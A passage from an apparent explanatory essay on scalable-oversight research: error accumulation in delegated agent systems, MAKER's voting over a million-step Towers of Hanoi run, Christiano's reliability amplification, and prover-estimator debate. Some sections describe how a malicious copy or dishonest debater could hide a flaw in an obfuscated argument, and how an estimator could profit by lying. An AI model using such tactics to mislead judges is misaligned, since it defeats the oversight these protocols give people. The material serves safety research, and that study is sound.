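The question "Did Marsh lie in court?" would not necessarily have helped, because it gives the model little reason to report a clock in passage 2. "Why do Marsh and the lighthouse log disagree by an hour?" would be much better, but nobody can ask that before reading passage 8. The tree would need a second pass, or a way for the node at passage 8 to send questions to the nodes for the earlier passages. Wu and colleagues think a learned decomposition might alleviate some of these problems but doubt it would resolve all of them.

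### Bad splits and bad answers

In the example of the ship's clock, the split was to blame rather than any single answer. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, represent bad splits and bad answers by separate terms in an equation. They model a single chain of reasoning in which a model repeatedly poses a subquestion, answers it and adjusts its belief. If $e_k$ is the error of that belief after step $k$, then

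$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} + \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

Here $\gamma_k$, between 0 and 1, is how far the model moves its belief at this step. The number $\alpha_k$, between −1 and 1, measures how well the subquestion targets what the model still has wrong, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error in the answer. (Jin and colleagues put a minus sign before the last term, which makes no difference because the random error is symmetric around zero.)

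Suppose that the error starts at 1, that $\gamma_k$ is always 0.5 and that every answer is perfect, so $\varepsilon_k=0$. After three steps, the error depends only on the subquestions:

| Subquestions | $\alpha_k$ | Error after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on target | 1 | 0.125 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 1 |
| Misleading | −0.5 | 1.95 |

Better answers can't make up for irrelevant or misleading questions. Averaging several answers would reduce only $\varepsilon_k$. The equation also leaves out correlated errors. Jin and colleagues include a third source of error, stopping the reasoning too early or too late.

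*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for long documents. Its framework has separate terms for the losses from dividing the task, from the model's mistakes on each piece, and from combining the results. Shorter pieces are easier for the model to read, but dividing the text into them cuts more connections like the one between the clock and the trial.

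Telling a bad split from a bad answer requires inspecting the individual steps. Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* describes a method for this, in which developers find the step that causes a wrong result and split it further. In Anthropic's 2023 study of question decomposition, a model answered each subquestion in a fresh context. This made its stated reasoning more faithful to how it actually reached its answer, but its answers were somewhat less accurate than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a single context.

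### What delegation costs today's models

Several current models can read a whole novel at once, so summarizing one no longer requires this tree. Developers still have models delegate to copies of themselves, partly because models tend to do worse as their input grows. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested whether delegation helps with simple prompts that ask for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Some facts were older than the models' training data and some were newer.

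The researchers compared the average accuracy of four models from 2025 in two setups. In the first, a single agent could search the web. In the second, a main agent handed the items to copies of itself. Only the copies could search, and the main agent saw only their final answers.

| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with search | 77% | 75% |
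| Main agent has to delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Main agent may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Forced delegation helped Qwen, the smallest of the four models, in six of eight comparisons, but it reduced GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth figures from 89% to 35%. A lack of searches can't explain the losses, because the copies together could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent.

One cause was that the main agent changed the question. When asked when the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, GPT-5 told a copy of itself to find the release year of a song with the same title. The copy correctly answered 2015. In Jin and colleagues' terms, the error was entirely in the subquestion. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it got the kind right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% for new ones.

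A bad question can also lead to a wrong answer. GPT-5 told another copy of itself to look for a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is also the title of a 2026 novel. The novel appeared three times in the copy's search results, but the copy guessed 1913, and the main agent adopted that answer.

Omission occurs in these systems too. When a website blocked access, a single agent got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% when the main agent had to delegate to copies. A single agent sees that it was blocked and can try another site, but a main agent learns this only if the copy mentions it. In one case, the main agent kept sending copies to the same blocked source. Telling copies to report such failures brought only limited gains.

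Details can also get lost when an agent delegates a task. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an agent that builds AI applications delegates the programming to a sub-agent, which sees only what the main agent writes to it. In 29 of 292 builds, the main agent had a necessary piece of information but never passed it on. The true number is probably higher, because a detail that arrived after the sub-agent had written the code counted as the sub-agent's mistake. On compliance-review tasks, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, versus 0.44 for the rest.

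### How far errors spread

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total budget of steps. They report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and that a central coordinator reduces this to 4.4.

These numbers estimate, from the length of the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many results are wrong. Teams of independent agents solved 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.18 times as often. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no statistically significant relation to performance.

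How well a task could be split made a much bigger difference. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate aspects of a company, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning in the game Minecraft, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and their messages took up the budget the team needed for reasoning. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, with very wide variation.

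These teams all had at most one level of delegation, so their results are little evidence of how errors grow with depth. *Recursive Language Models*, the 2025 technique in which a model calls copies of itself, allows more levels. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reproduced it and found that a second level reduced accuracy. In a test that required finding information in a text, the copies sometimes ignored the text and gave mathematical and physical constants from memory. Some kept launching new calls to check answers they already had, and a single query could take more than 12 minutes.

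*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defends deeper trees on the grounds that mistakes can also spread through a single long chain of reasoning, so error accumulation is not a special weakness of recursion. It also proves that recursion to a fixed depth gives no advantage in computational power over a single context, whereas unlimited depth gives an exponential one. The theoretical benefits therefore come from deep trees, but nearly all published measurements are of shallow ones. In the recursive models that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines, as in OpenAI's book tree, each copy returns only its answer. The copy above cannot see what was left out, so every additional level is another chance to lose a relevant detail.

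## A million-step puzzle solved without error by voting

The book summaries failed mainly because details were lost on the way up the tree. When agents make random errors, a well-known remedy is to ask several copies and take a vote. In November 2025, researchers at the IT company Cognizant's AI Lab tried this on a puzzle that takes more than a million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that their system, MAKER, solved it without a single wrong move.

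The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575.

### How random errors add up

If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, all $s$ steps succeed with probability

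$$(1-e)^s$$

| Error rate per step | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed | Chance that 1,048,575 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 35% |
| 1 in ten million | 99.99% | 90% |

Language models do badly when they solve the puzzle in one go, even when they know how. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models a simple algorithm for ten disks and asked them to list the first moves. Their accuracy collapsed as the list grew longer, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate. The paper takes this as evidence that the models made random mistakes rather than failed to reason.

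Errors in different steps may not be independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives limits that hold whether or not they are. If each of $s$ steps has error rate $e$, the chance that every step succeeds lies between $1-se$ and $1-e$. For 500 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the limits are 50% and 99.9%, while independence gives 61%. The upper limit applies when all the errors fall in the same few runs, so dependence between steps can help, unlike correlated errors among copies that answer the same question.

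### One agent for each move

MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. Each call, or agent, returns its move and the resulting position, which go into the next agent's prompt. The agents thus form a chain, not a branching tree, and none sees earlier agents' reasoning.

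For each move, MAKER collects replies from copies of the model until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly. MAKER also throws away replies that are too long or in the wrong format and asks again, a step called red-flagging.

This kind of voting needs small steps. An agent that gets each move right 99% of the time would produce a perfect sequence of 1,000 moves only about once in 23,000 attempts, so almost no two replies would match and the vote would hardly ever end. The expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent, but with one move per agent, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

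### How much a vote helps

Suppose that a copy gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, since wrong votes that were spread over several answers would be easier to beat. The chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any series of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ votes ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original series has $k$ more right votes and $k$ fewer wrong ones, so it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such series, whatever its length, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

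At $p=0.99$ the odds are $99^k$ to 1. Over a million steps, this gives:

| Required lead $k$ | Chance that the vote on one step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single reply) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of four votes takes about 4.1 replies per step on average, compared with 3.1 for a lead of three. That extra reply per step turns a run that would probably fail into one that almost certainly succeeds. A task a hundred times as long would need a lead of about five votes.

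### The run with 20 disks

The researchers measured how often various models got single moves wrong. The error rates hardly changed as the number of disks increased, and small, cheap models did about as well as more advanced ones. Among the proprietary models, they chose gpt-4.1-mini because it had the lowest expected total cost, although one other model made fewer errors and another cost less per word. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked even cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

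They aimed for a 95% chance of success. According to the formula, a lead of $k=3$ is enough if a copy gets no more than about one move in 275 wrong, and gpt-4.1-mini's short replies were wrong about once in a thousand.

All 1,048,575 moves were correct. Most votes ended after three replies, and the number of undecided moves then fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts. The run would also have succeeded under a simpler rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

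In amplification terms, this was a full expansion of a very large task. It took more than three million model calls, and it was possible because the task was short enough for someone to pay for them all.

### Mistakes that copies share

The formula assumes that copies err independently. Before the run, the researchers tested this by giving gpt-4.1-mini the same 10,000 random moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the first two replies should both be wrong on about one move in a million. When the researchers accepted replies of up to 2,048 tokens and repaired faulty formatting, they found many more such moves than independence predicts.

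Overlong replies were one reason. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, the error rate rose to around 10%. In one example, the model treated a disk as free to move although the smallest disk lay on top of it. It then found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been exactly one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. Discarding replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format removed some of these shared errors. It barely changed the average error rate because it affected so few replies.

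Move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the two wrong replies that the researchers print, the model read a peg from the wrong end, so it took the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. One reply then listed disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and the other at the top. The vote compares positions as well as moves, so it counted these as different answers. If it had compared only moves, the correct answer would have had to beat their combined votes.

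Both wrong replies also describe positions that break the rules, with a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER's format check accepted them because it confirms that each disk appears exactly once but ignores their order, which a few lines of code could check.

The researchers say that a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and that one such move can be enough to make a long task fail. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or mixing different models, so that the copies are less likely to make the same mistake.

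### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed adding redundancy to amplification in 2016, as a defence against the rare copy that turns malicious. Each round of amplification makes an answer depend on more copies, so reliability falls as ability grows, and even a tiny error rate can become large after a few rounds. Reliability amplification is meant to offset this. Roughly, three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes.

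Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a given copy is malicious. Two of the three are malicious with probability of about $3\varepsilon^2$, which is small enough to ignore. Exactly one is malicious with probability of about $3\varepsilon$. If the two honest copies couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones, the group would pick the malicious proposal a third of the time, and the risk would be $\varepsilon$, the same as with a single copy. Voting therefore reduces the risk only if honest copies recognise each other's proposals more often than chance. If they always do, the risk falls to about $3\varepsilon^2$.

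Whether this keeps up with amplification depends on where the error rate starts. Suppose that a round of amplification multiplies the error rate by ten, and that the vote then works as well as it can. The new rate is

$$3\,(10\varepsilon)^2 = 300\,\varepsilon^2$$

which is lower than $\varepsilon$ only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in 300. Starting from 1 in 1,000, one round brings the rate down to 3 in 10,000. Starting from 1 in 100, it goes up to 3 in 100, and the next round makes matters far worse.

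A move in the Towers of Hanoi has one correct answer, so careful copies agree without discussing it. Christiano wanted to cover decisions with many acceptable answers. Suppose a decision has 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies choose among them at random. If copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can push the error rate below 1%. Long tasks add another problem, because three copies may start with three different plans. Once the group adopts one copy's first step, only that copy knows how to continue, and the others can't take over if it fails. Christiano therefore wanted the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. MAKER didn't have this problem, because the next agent can get everything it needs from the position of the disks.

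Christiano also assumed that the copies are about equally capable, because a malicious copy much cleverer than the others could win the discussion even when outnumbered. Copies that criticise each other's proposals also have less time to think about their own.

One reader objected that the proposal would backfire on questions that copies usually get wrong. The reader then decided that reliability amplification must instead be about the chance that a copy turns bad whatever the question, and wondered where that chance would come from. But the original objection was right for ordinary mistakes.

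### When most copies are wrong

MAKER works only if a correct answer to each step is likely to come up and no wrong answer is likelier. Suppose that copies get some step right 10% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, much like the copies in the prime-factor example, which usually miss a divisor in their interval. With $k=3$, the right answer wins once in 730 votes:

$$\frac{1}{1+9^3}=\frac{1}{730}$$

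A single copy would have been right one time in ten. Requiring a larger lead in the vote lowers the chance of a correct answer, and a lead of $k=5$ brings it down to about 1 in 59,000.

A good average can hide such a step. In a task of 1,000 steps, copies might get 999 steps right 99.9% of the time and the remaining one 10% of the time. Their average accuracy is 99.8%, from which the formula for $k=3$ predicts almost certain success, but the whole task succeeds only about once in 730 attempts. A developer would have to test the bad step to notice the problem, and a random sample of 100 steps would miss it nine times in ten.

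This happens in practice, in a puzzle far shorter than the Towers of Hanoi. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces must swap sides along a row with one empty cell. The puzzle takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 with 13 pieces a side. Models again received the optimal strategy and made each move in a separate call. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle.

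| Pieces per side | Moves | One reply per move | Vote with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most moves were almost always correct, but with 12 or more pieces a side, o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. It usually chose the right move and then miscopied the row, leaving out one checker from a long run of red ones. GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue checker. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 100% of attempts with 14 pieces a side, never with 15, and in 96% with 16. A hard position that appears at some sizes but not others would produce this pattern, whereas steadily accumulating errors would not.

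Pushkin and Abbé conclude that more votes would not help on these moves, because the copies give the same wrong answer. They doubt that red-flagging would catch errors the model makes confidently, but they compared their method only with voting and did not test red-flagging. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, which supports mixing models.

Their own method, also called LEAD, gives the copies more context. If the first replies disagree, LEAD asks for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and takes a vote on the overlapping predictions. In one example, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Splitting the task into single moves had therefore made this move harder, which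 is awkward for factored cognition because it deliberately limits what each copy sees.

LEAD detects a problem only if the first replies differ. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2's 17 first replies often all gave the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first replies to 70, and LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles. Each solution used about 44 million tokens, compared with two million for ordinary voting, which solved none.

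### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

A checker can help with a step that no number of votes would get right. Aksu considers a checker that accepts right answers with probability $\beta$ and wrong ones with probability $\alpha$. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $\beta/\alpha$. If copies are right 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones multiplies those odds by 90, to 10 to 1, so an accepted answer is right 91% of the time. MAKER would need about ten replies for each one that the checker accepted.

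The calculation requires the checker's mistakes to be independent of the mistakes of the copy that answered. A program that checks whether any disk rests on a smaller one meets this condition. Another copy of the same model does not if it reads the same peg from the wrong end, and if it accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones, its approval doesn't change the odds that an answer is right. Aksu shows that shared causes of error set a minimum on a committee's error rate whenever they can make its members less accurate than chance, so a committee can improve without limit only if its members differ from one another.

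A node in a cooperative tree may have no good check. The false claim split into 1,048,576 leaves has almost exactly as many parts as this puzzle has moves, and only one leaf is false. If copies that can't settle the side questions voted on that leaf, they would all choose the same wrong answer.

### A strategy that came with the prompt

The researchers wrote the strategy into every prompt. This strategy also fixed the decomposition, so MAKER never had to choose a subquestion. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from finding one. They accept that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and say they wanted to test how far language models can carry out a long task.

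The strategy works only for an even number of disks. If somebody gave it to MAKER with an odd number, agents who followed their instructions perfectly would build the tower on the wrong peg. Three disks are enough to show it. The lists run from the bottom disk to the top one:

| Move | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| Disk 1 clockwise | 3, 2 | 1 | |
| Disk 2, the only other legal move | 3 | 1 | 2 |
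| Disk 1 clockwise | 3 | | 2, 1 |
| Disk 3 | | 3 | 2, 1 |
| Disk 1 clockwise | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Disk 2 | 1 | 3, 2 | |
| Disk 1 clockwise | | 3, 2, 1 | |

Every move is legal and follows the strategy, but the tower ends up on the middle peg instead of the right one. With 21 disks, the same thing would happen after 2,097,151 moves. Voting would make this wrong result more certain, because it corrects departures from the instructions. Anybody can see that the finished tower is on the wrong peg, but somebody who asked a tree for a transit plan might not know what the right result looks like.

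*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* also includes a small experiment in which the model, again gpt-4.1-mini, had to work out how to split the task itself. It had to multiply two five- or six-digit numbers. Some agents proposed ways to break the problem into two simpler ones, with a rule for combining the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to a fixed depth, then solved the smallest pieces and voted on the answers and on each combination. As the number of votes required to win increased, accuracy rose to 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones.

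The researchers call this preliminary. It is encouraging because the main experiment left out choosing a split. But the usual ways to split multiplication are taught in school, and a language model has probably seen them many times, so the voters were choosing among familiar options. Voting can remove a split that one copy proposed carelessly, but not one with a fault that all the copies overlook. The researchers leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into steps small enough for a model to get right, or for which finding such a split would take too much computation.

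## Prover-estimator debate compared with a cooperative tree

Copies that vote on a split can reject one that a single copy proposed carelessly, but they will keep a flawed split if they all overlook the flaw. Debate gives an opponent a reason to look for such flaws, though in earlier versions a dishonest debater could hide a flaw where an honest opponent couldn't find it. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute proposed prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent can win without finding the flaw. But this method also rejects some true claims. How much of it a cooperative tree could use depends on how the two settings differ.

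### Who splits the question, and who looks for the fault

| | Debate | Cooperative tree |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the split | A debater who already has an answer to defend | The person or model at each node, who is still looking for the answer |
| Who chooses which part to examine | Usually the opponent | Nobody, unless somebody expands the tree |
| What an agent with limited computing power must be able to do | Defend a true answer, or find the flaw in a false one | Find a good split, or answer the subquestion it receives |
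| What counts as failure | Training rewards a false answer | A false answer becomes a training target |

Debaters start from a conclusion and can work backwards to an argument for it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on one step, the construction of a prime that isn't on a given finite list of primes. A debater who knows the proof can show the judge that step straight away. Somebody at the root of an HCH tree who has never seen the proof has to think of the step, and most people wouldn't. So debate needs a correct tree that a debater knows, whereas the people in HCH have to find the tree themselves.

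Suppose there are 10,000 ways to split a question, only one of them works, and a node has time to try 100 at random. It has a 1% chance of finding the one that works. A very large tree could try many more. A binary tree with 99 levels below the root has about $10^{30}$ nodes, and amplification with perfect distillation would need only 99 rounds to imitate it. But trying more splits helps only if somebody can recognise the one that worked, and a split returns answers even when its subquestions are unanswerable.

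As Barnes explained to Filan, a debate judge can be confident in the whole tree if an opponent looking for a flaw ends up at a sound leaf. A sound leaf in a cooperative tree is much weaker evidence about the rest, because nobody chose it as the most likely place for a flaw.

This advantage disappears when the opponent doesn't know where to look. Hidden faults should also be rarer in a cooperative tree, where nobody gains by hiding them, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

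### The limit on what bounded debaters can show

The 2018 paper that introduced debate includes a proof that a judge with little time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. One example is working out which player can force a win in certain board games. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long, by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

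Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, one can trust only their answers to problems in a much smaller class called MA, for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of manageable length, and Arthur checks it quickly, with a small chance of error.

A judge can't tell a huge honest argument from an obfuscated one. A reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each can quote the other's unsupported sentences. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out.

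*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a later protocol that works within that limit. One AI writes out every step in a form that people can judge, the other points to a step that it considers wrong, and a person checks that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The full argument can still be too long to write out. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps of its own and each corresponds to 1,000 steps that a person could judge, the full argument has a million steps. Expanding only the disputed step would reduce this to about 2,000, but that doesn't work for an obfuscated argument because the opponent doesn't know which step to dispute.

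Barnes and Christiano describe the problem as a possible limitation of both debate and amplification, but their reasoning about MA concerns debaters. Amplification has no opponent to mislead and doesn't require anyone to write out an argument, so a model could give correct answers whose full tree nobody could ever produce. But the limit on knowing that those answers are correct still applies. If the model might be guessing when its answer replaces the rest of the tree, somebody has to check that part of the tree, which requires either a tree small enough to expand or a reason to think the model can answer such questions.

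The number of leaves can exaggerate the difficulty. If the permutation puzzle from the 2018 experiments has 64 elements and $k = 2^{50}$, the tree has about $10^{15}$ leaves but only 3,200 different subquestions, one for each element at each of the 50 levels. A developer could write down and check every one. This doesn't work for the factoring example because its intervals are all different.

### How prover-estimator debate works

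In prover-estimator debate, the prover defends an answer and chooses how to split it into smaller claims, and the estimator only judges how likely claims are to be true. This account follows the corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), in which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues fixed a mistake in the protocol's main theorem in July 2026.

At the start, the prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. Each round then goes as follows:

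1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random process draws one combination according to these probabilities. If it makes the current claim come out true, the outcome $m$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
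5. The prover receives a payment from the estimator, or pays one, depending on whether it named the right direction.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim with the probability that the estimator has just given it.

In the last round there is no further split, and human judgment supplies the outcome. Let $\hat p$ be the estimator's probability for the current claim, and let $s$ be 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. With $k$ splits still to come, the payment is

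$$\frac{s\,(m-\hat p)}{\rho^{k}}$$

The number $\rho$ is at least 1 and measures how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts. The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ in every round. The prover also gets an initial reward if a random draw from the estimator's opening probability matches the prover's answer. This reward is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of splits in a full debate.

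In earlier protocols, the opponent chose which subclaim to attack. In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to show that the estimator is wrong, so the estimator doesn't have to find a flaw.

### One false part among ten

Suppose the prover claims that a 100-line program is correct. A test has failed, so both sides know a line is wrong, but neither can tell which. The prover splits the program into ten blocks of ten lines and claims each block is correct. This is the simplest kind of obfuscated argument, in which one subclaim out of $q$ is false.

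The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It treats exactly one of the ten blocks as faulty, with each equally likely to be the faulty one. Each block is then 90% likely to be correct, but the probability that all ten are correct is 0, which agrees with the estimate for the whole program. If the estimator had multiplied the ten probabilities as if they were independent, the prover could have claimed that the opening estimate was too low and gained 0.35 on average, before division by the stakes factor.

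The prover picks a block, says that 90% is too low because most blocks are fine, and splits the block into its ten lines. The estimator gives a 90% probability that all ten lines are right and a 1% probability for each line that it is the wrong one. This agrees with its earlier 90%, so the prover again gains nothing on average. The prover then picks a line and says that 99% is too low.

A person checks the line. In 99 out of 100 such debates the line is right and the prover gains 0.01. In the remaining debate it is wrong and the prover loses 0.99:

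$$99 \times 0.01 - 1 \times 0.99 = 0$$

So the prover's false claim earns nothing on average, even though the estimator never knew where the mistake was. In an ordinary recursive debate, an opponent with the same knowledge would have had to guess, and would have missed the wrong line 99 times out of 100.

This works only if the estimator knows about as much as the prover. If the prover knew which block was faulty, it could pick that block, say that 90% is too high, and win 0.9. A reader raised this problem in a comment on the plain-language post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Irving replied that the two sides are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator could also be given access to the prover's reasoning. He said the argument doesn't hold if the prover is much stronger.

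For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist and that the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover to produce them. The proof starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and looks for a test, built from the prover's abilities, that can tell these estimates from the true answers. It corrects the estimates accordingly and repeats until no such test is left, which takes a limited number of corrections. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary training would find it.

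### Why a true claim needs a stable split

Now suppose the program is correct, and an obstinate estimator gives the same probabilities as before, which are 0 for the whole program, 90% for each block and 99% for each line. Its error is 1 for the whole program, but only 0.1 for a block and 0.01 for a line. An honest prover who calls every estimate too low gains 0.01 in the last round. If $\rho$ is 2, an honest estimator would have lost 1/8, so the obstinate one does better by lying.

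The obstinate estimator insists that there must be a mistake somewhere, which is the complaint Barnes and Christiano worried about. The protocol can tell a correct program from one with a single hidden mistake only by the 0.01, which is one over the number of lines.

The lie is easy to tell because a small error in every part adds up to a complete reversal of the conclusion. The corrected definition of stability limits this. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, however the errors depend on one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

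For nine subclaims, the values are as follows. (The last column uses the smallest $\rho$ that fits each case.)

| How the nine subclaims support the claim | Smallest $\rho$ | Chance of a wrong conclusion if each subanswer has a 1% chance of being wrong | Honest prover's reward with five levels of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine have to be true, and they are | 9 | up to 9% | 1/531,441 |
| A majority is enough, and six are true | 3 | up to 3% | 1/729 |
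| A majority is enough, and all nine are true | 1.8 | up to 1.8% | about 1/34 |

In the second row, an estimator that wants to reverse the conclusion has to overturn two of the six true subclaims. If it spreads its doubt evenly across all six, it has to give each a one-in-three chance of being false, and the prover can then attack an error of that size.

An honest prover wins with a stable split because the estimator's error can shrink by at most a factor of $\rho$ per round, while the stakes grow by the same factor. The prover always picks the subclaim where the estimator is furthest from the truth. If the estimator's opening probability is off by $e$, its total gain compared with telling the truth is at most

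$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}-\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}\right)e$$

which is negative whenever $\rho$ is greater than 1.

The 2025 version defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Three researchers who joined for the new version, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found that this broke the proof and replaced it with a limit on each subclaim's overall probability. Barnes had read the older definition as excluding every argument in which all the steps must be right. Such arguments qualify under the new one with $\rho = q$, but this helps little. Developers would need about as many debates as the tree has leaves before a difference showed up in training, the same as if an opponent picked branches at random. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses the same measure, which theorists call fractional block sensitivity.

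### The two guarantees

For a true claim, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the prover can correctly answer every subquestion in its tree and that every split it uses is $\rho$-stable. The prover then earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. Only one stable way to split the question needs to exist, because a prover in training learns to avoid unstable splits that lose.

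The guarantee against false claims needs neither condition. For any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that limits the prover's payoff, averaged over the questions, to

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The developer can make $\eta$ as small as needed by allowing the estimator more computation. A prover that answers 60% of the questions correctly then earns hardly more than 60% of what an honest and competent prover would, so the developer can tell from the payoffs whether training has worked. Stability matters only for accepting true claims. If the only correct argument the prover knows is unstable, the protocol rejects it because it can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one.

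Both guarantees hold on average, so a false claim can still win a particular debate. The guarantees therefore support using the payoffs for training more than relying on a single verdict.

The compute bounds are also larger than "somewhat more" suggests. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theory suits claims that are split into only a few parts. The bound also grows with $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ has to be smaller than the honest prover's reward. For deep trees, the bound is therefore smaller than full expansion only if $\rho$ is below $\sqrt{q}$. Only the last row of the table meets this condition. These are worst-case bounds, however, and a trained estimator might need far less compute.

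### What a cooperative tree could borrow

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments problem also occurs in amplification, but they don't work through an example. In their account, a dishonest system chooses a bad decomposition on purpose. Part of their remedy would also help when the bad decomposition is unintentional.

The easiest part of prover-estimator debate to borrow for a cooperative tree is its probabilities for combinations of answers. $H$ could show one copy all ten subquestions about the program and ask which combinations of answers are likely. A copy that knows about the failed test would say that exactly one block is faulty. But that copy would have to see all the subquestions at once, which partly gives up the narrow view that each copy normally has.

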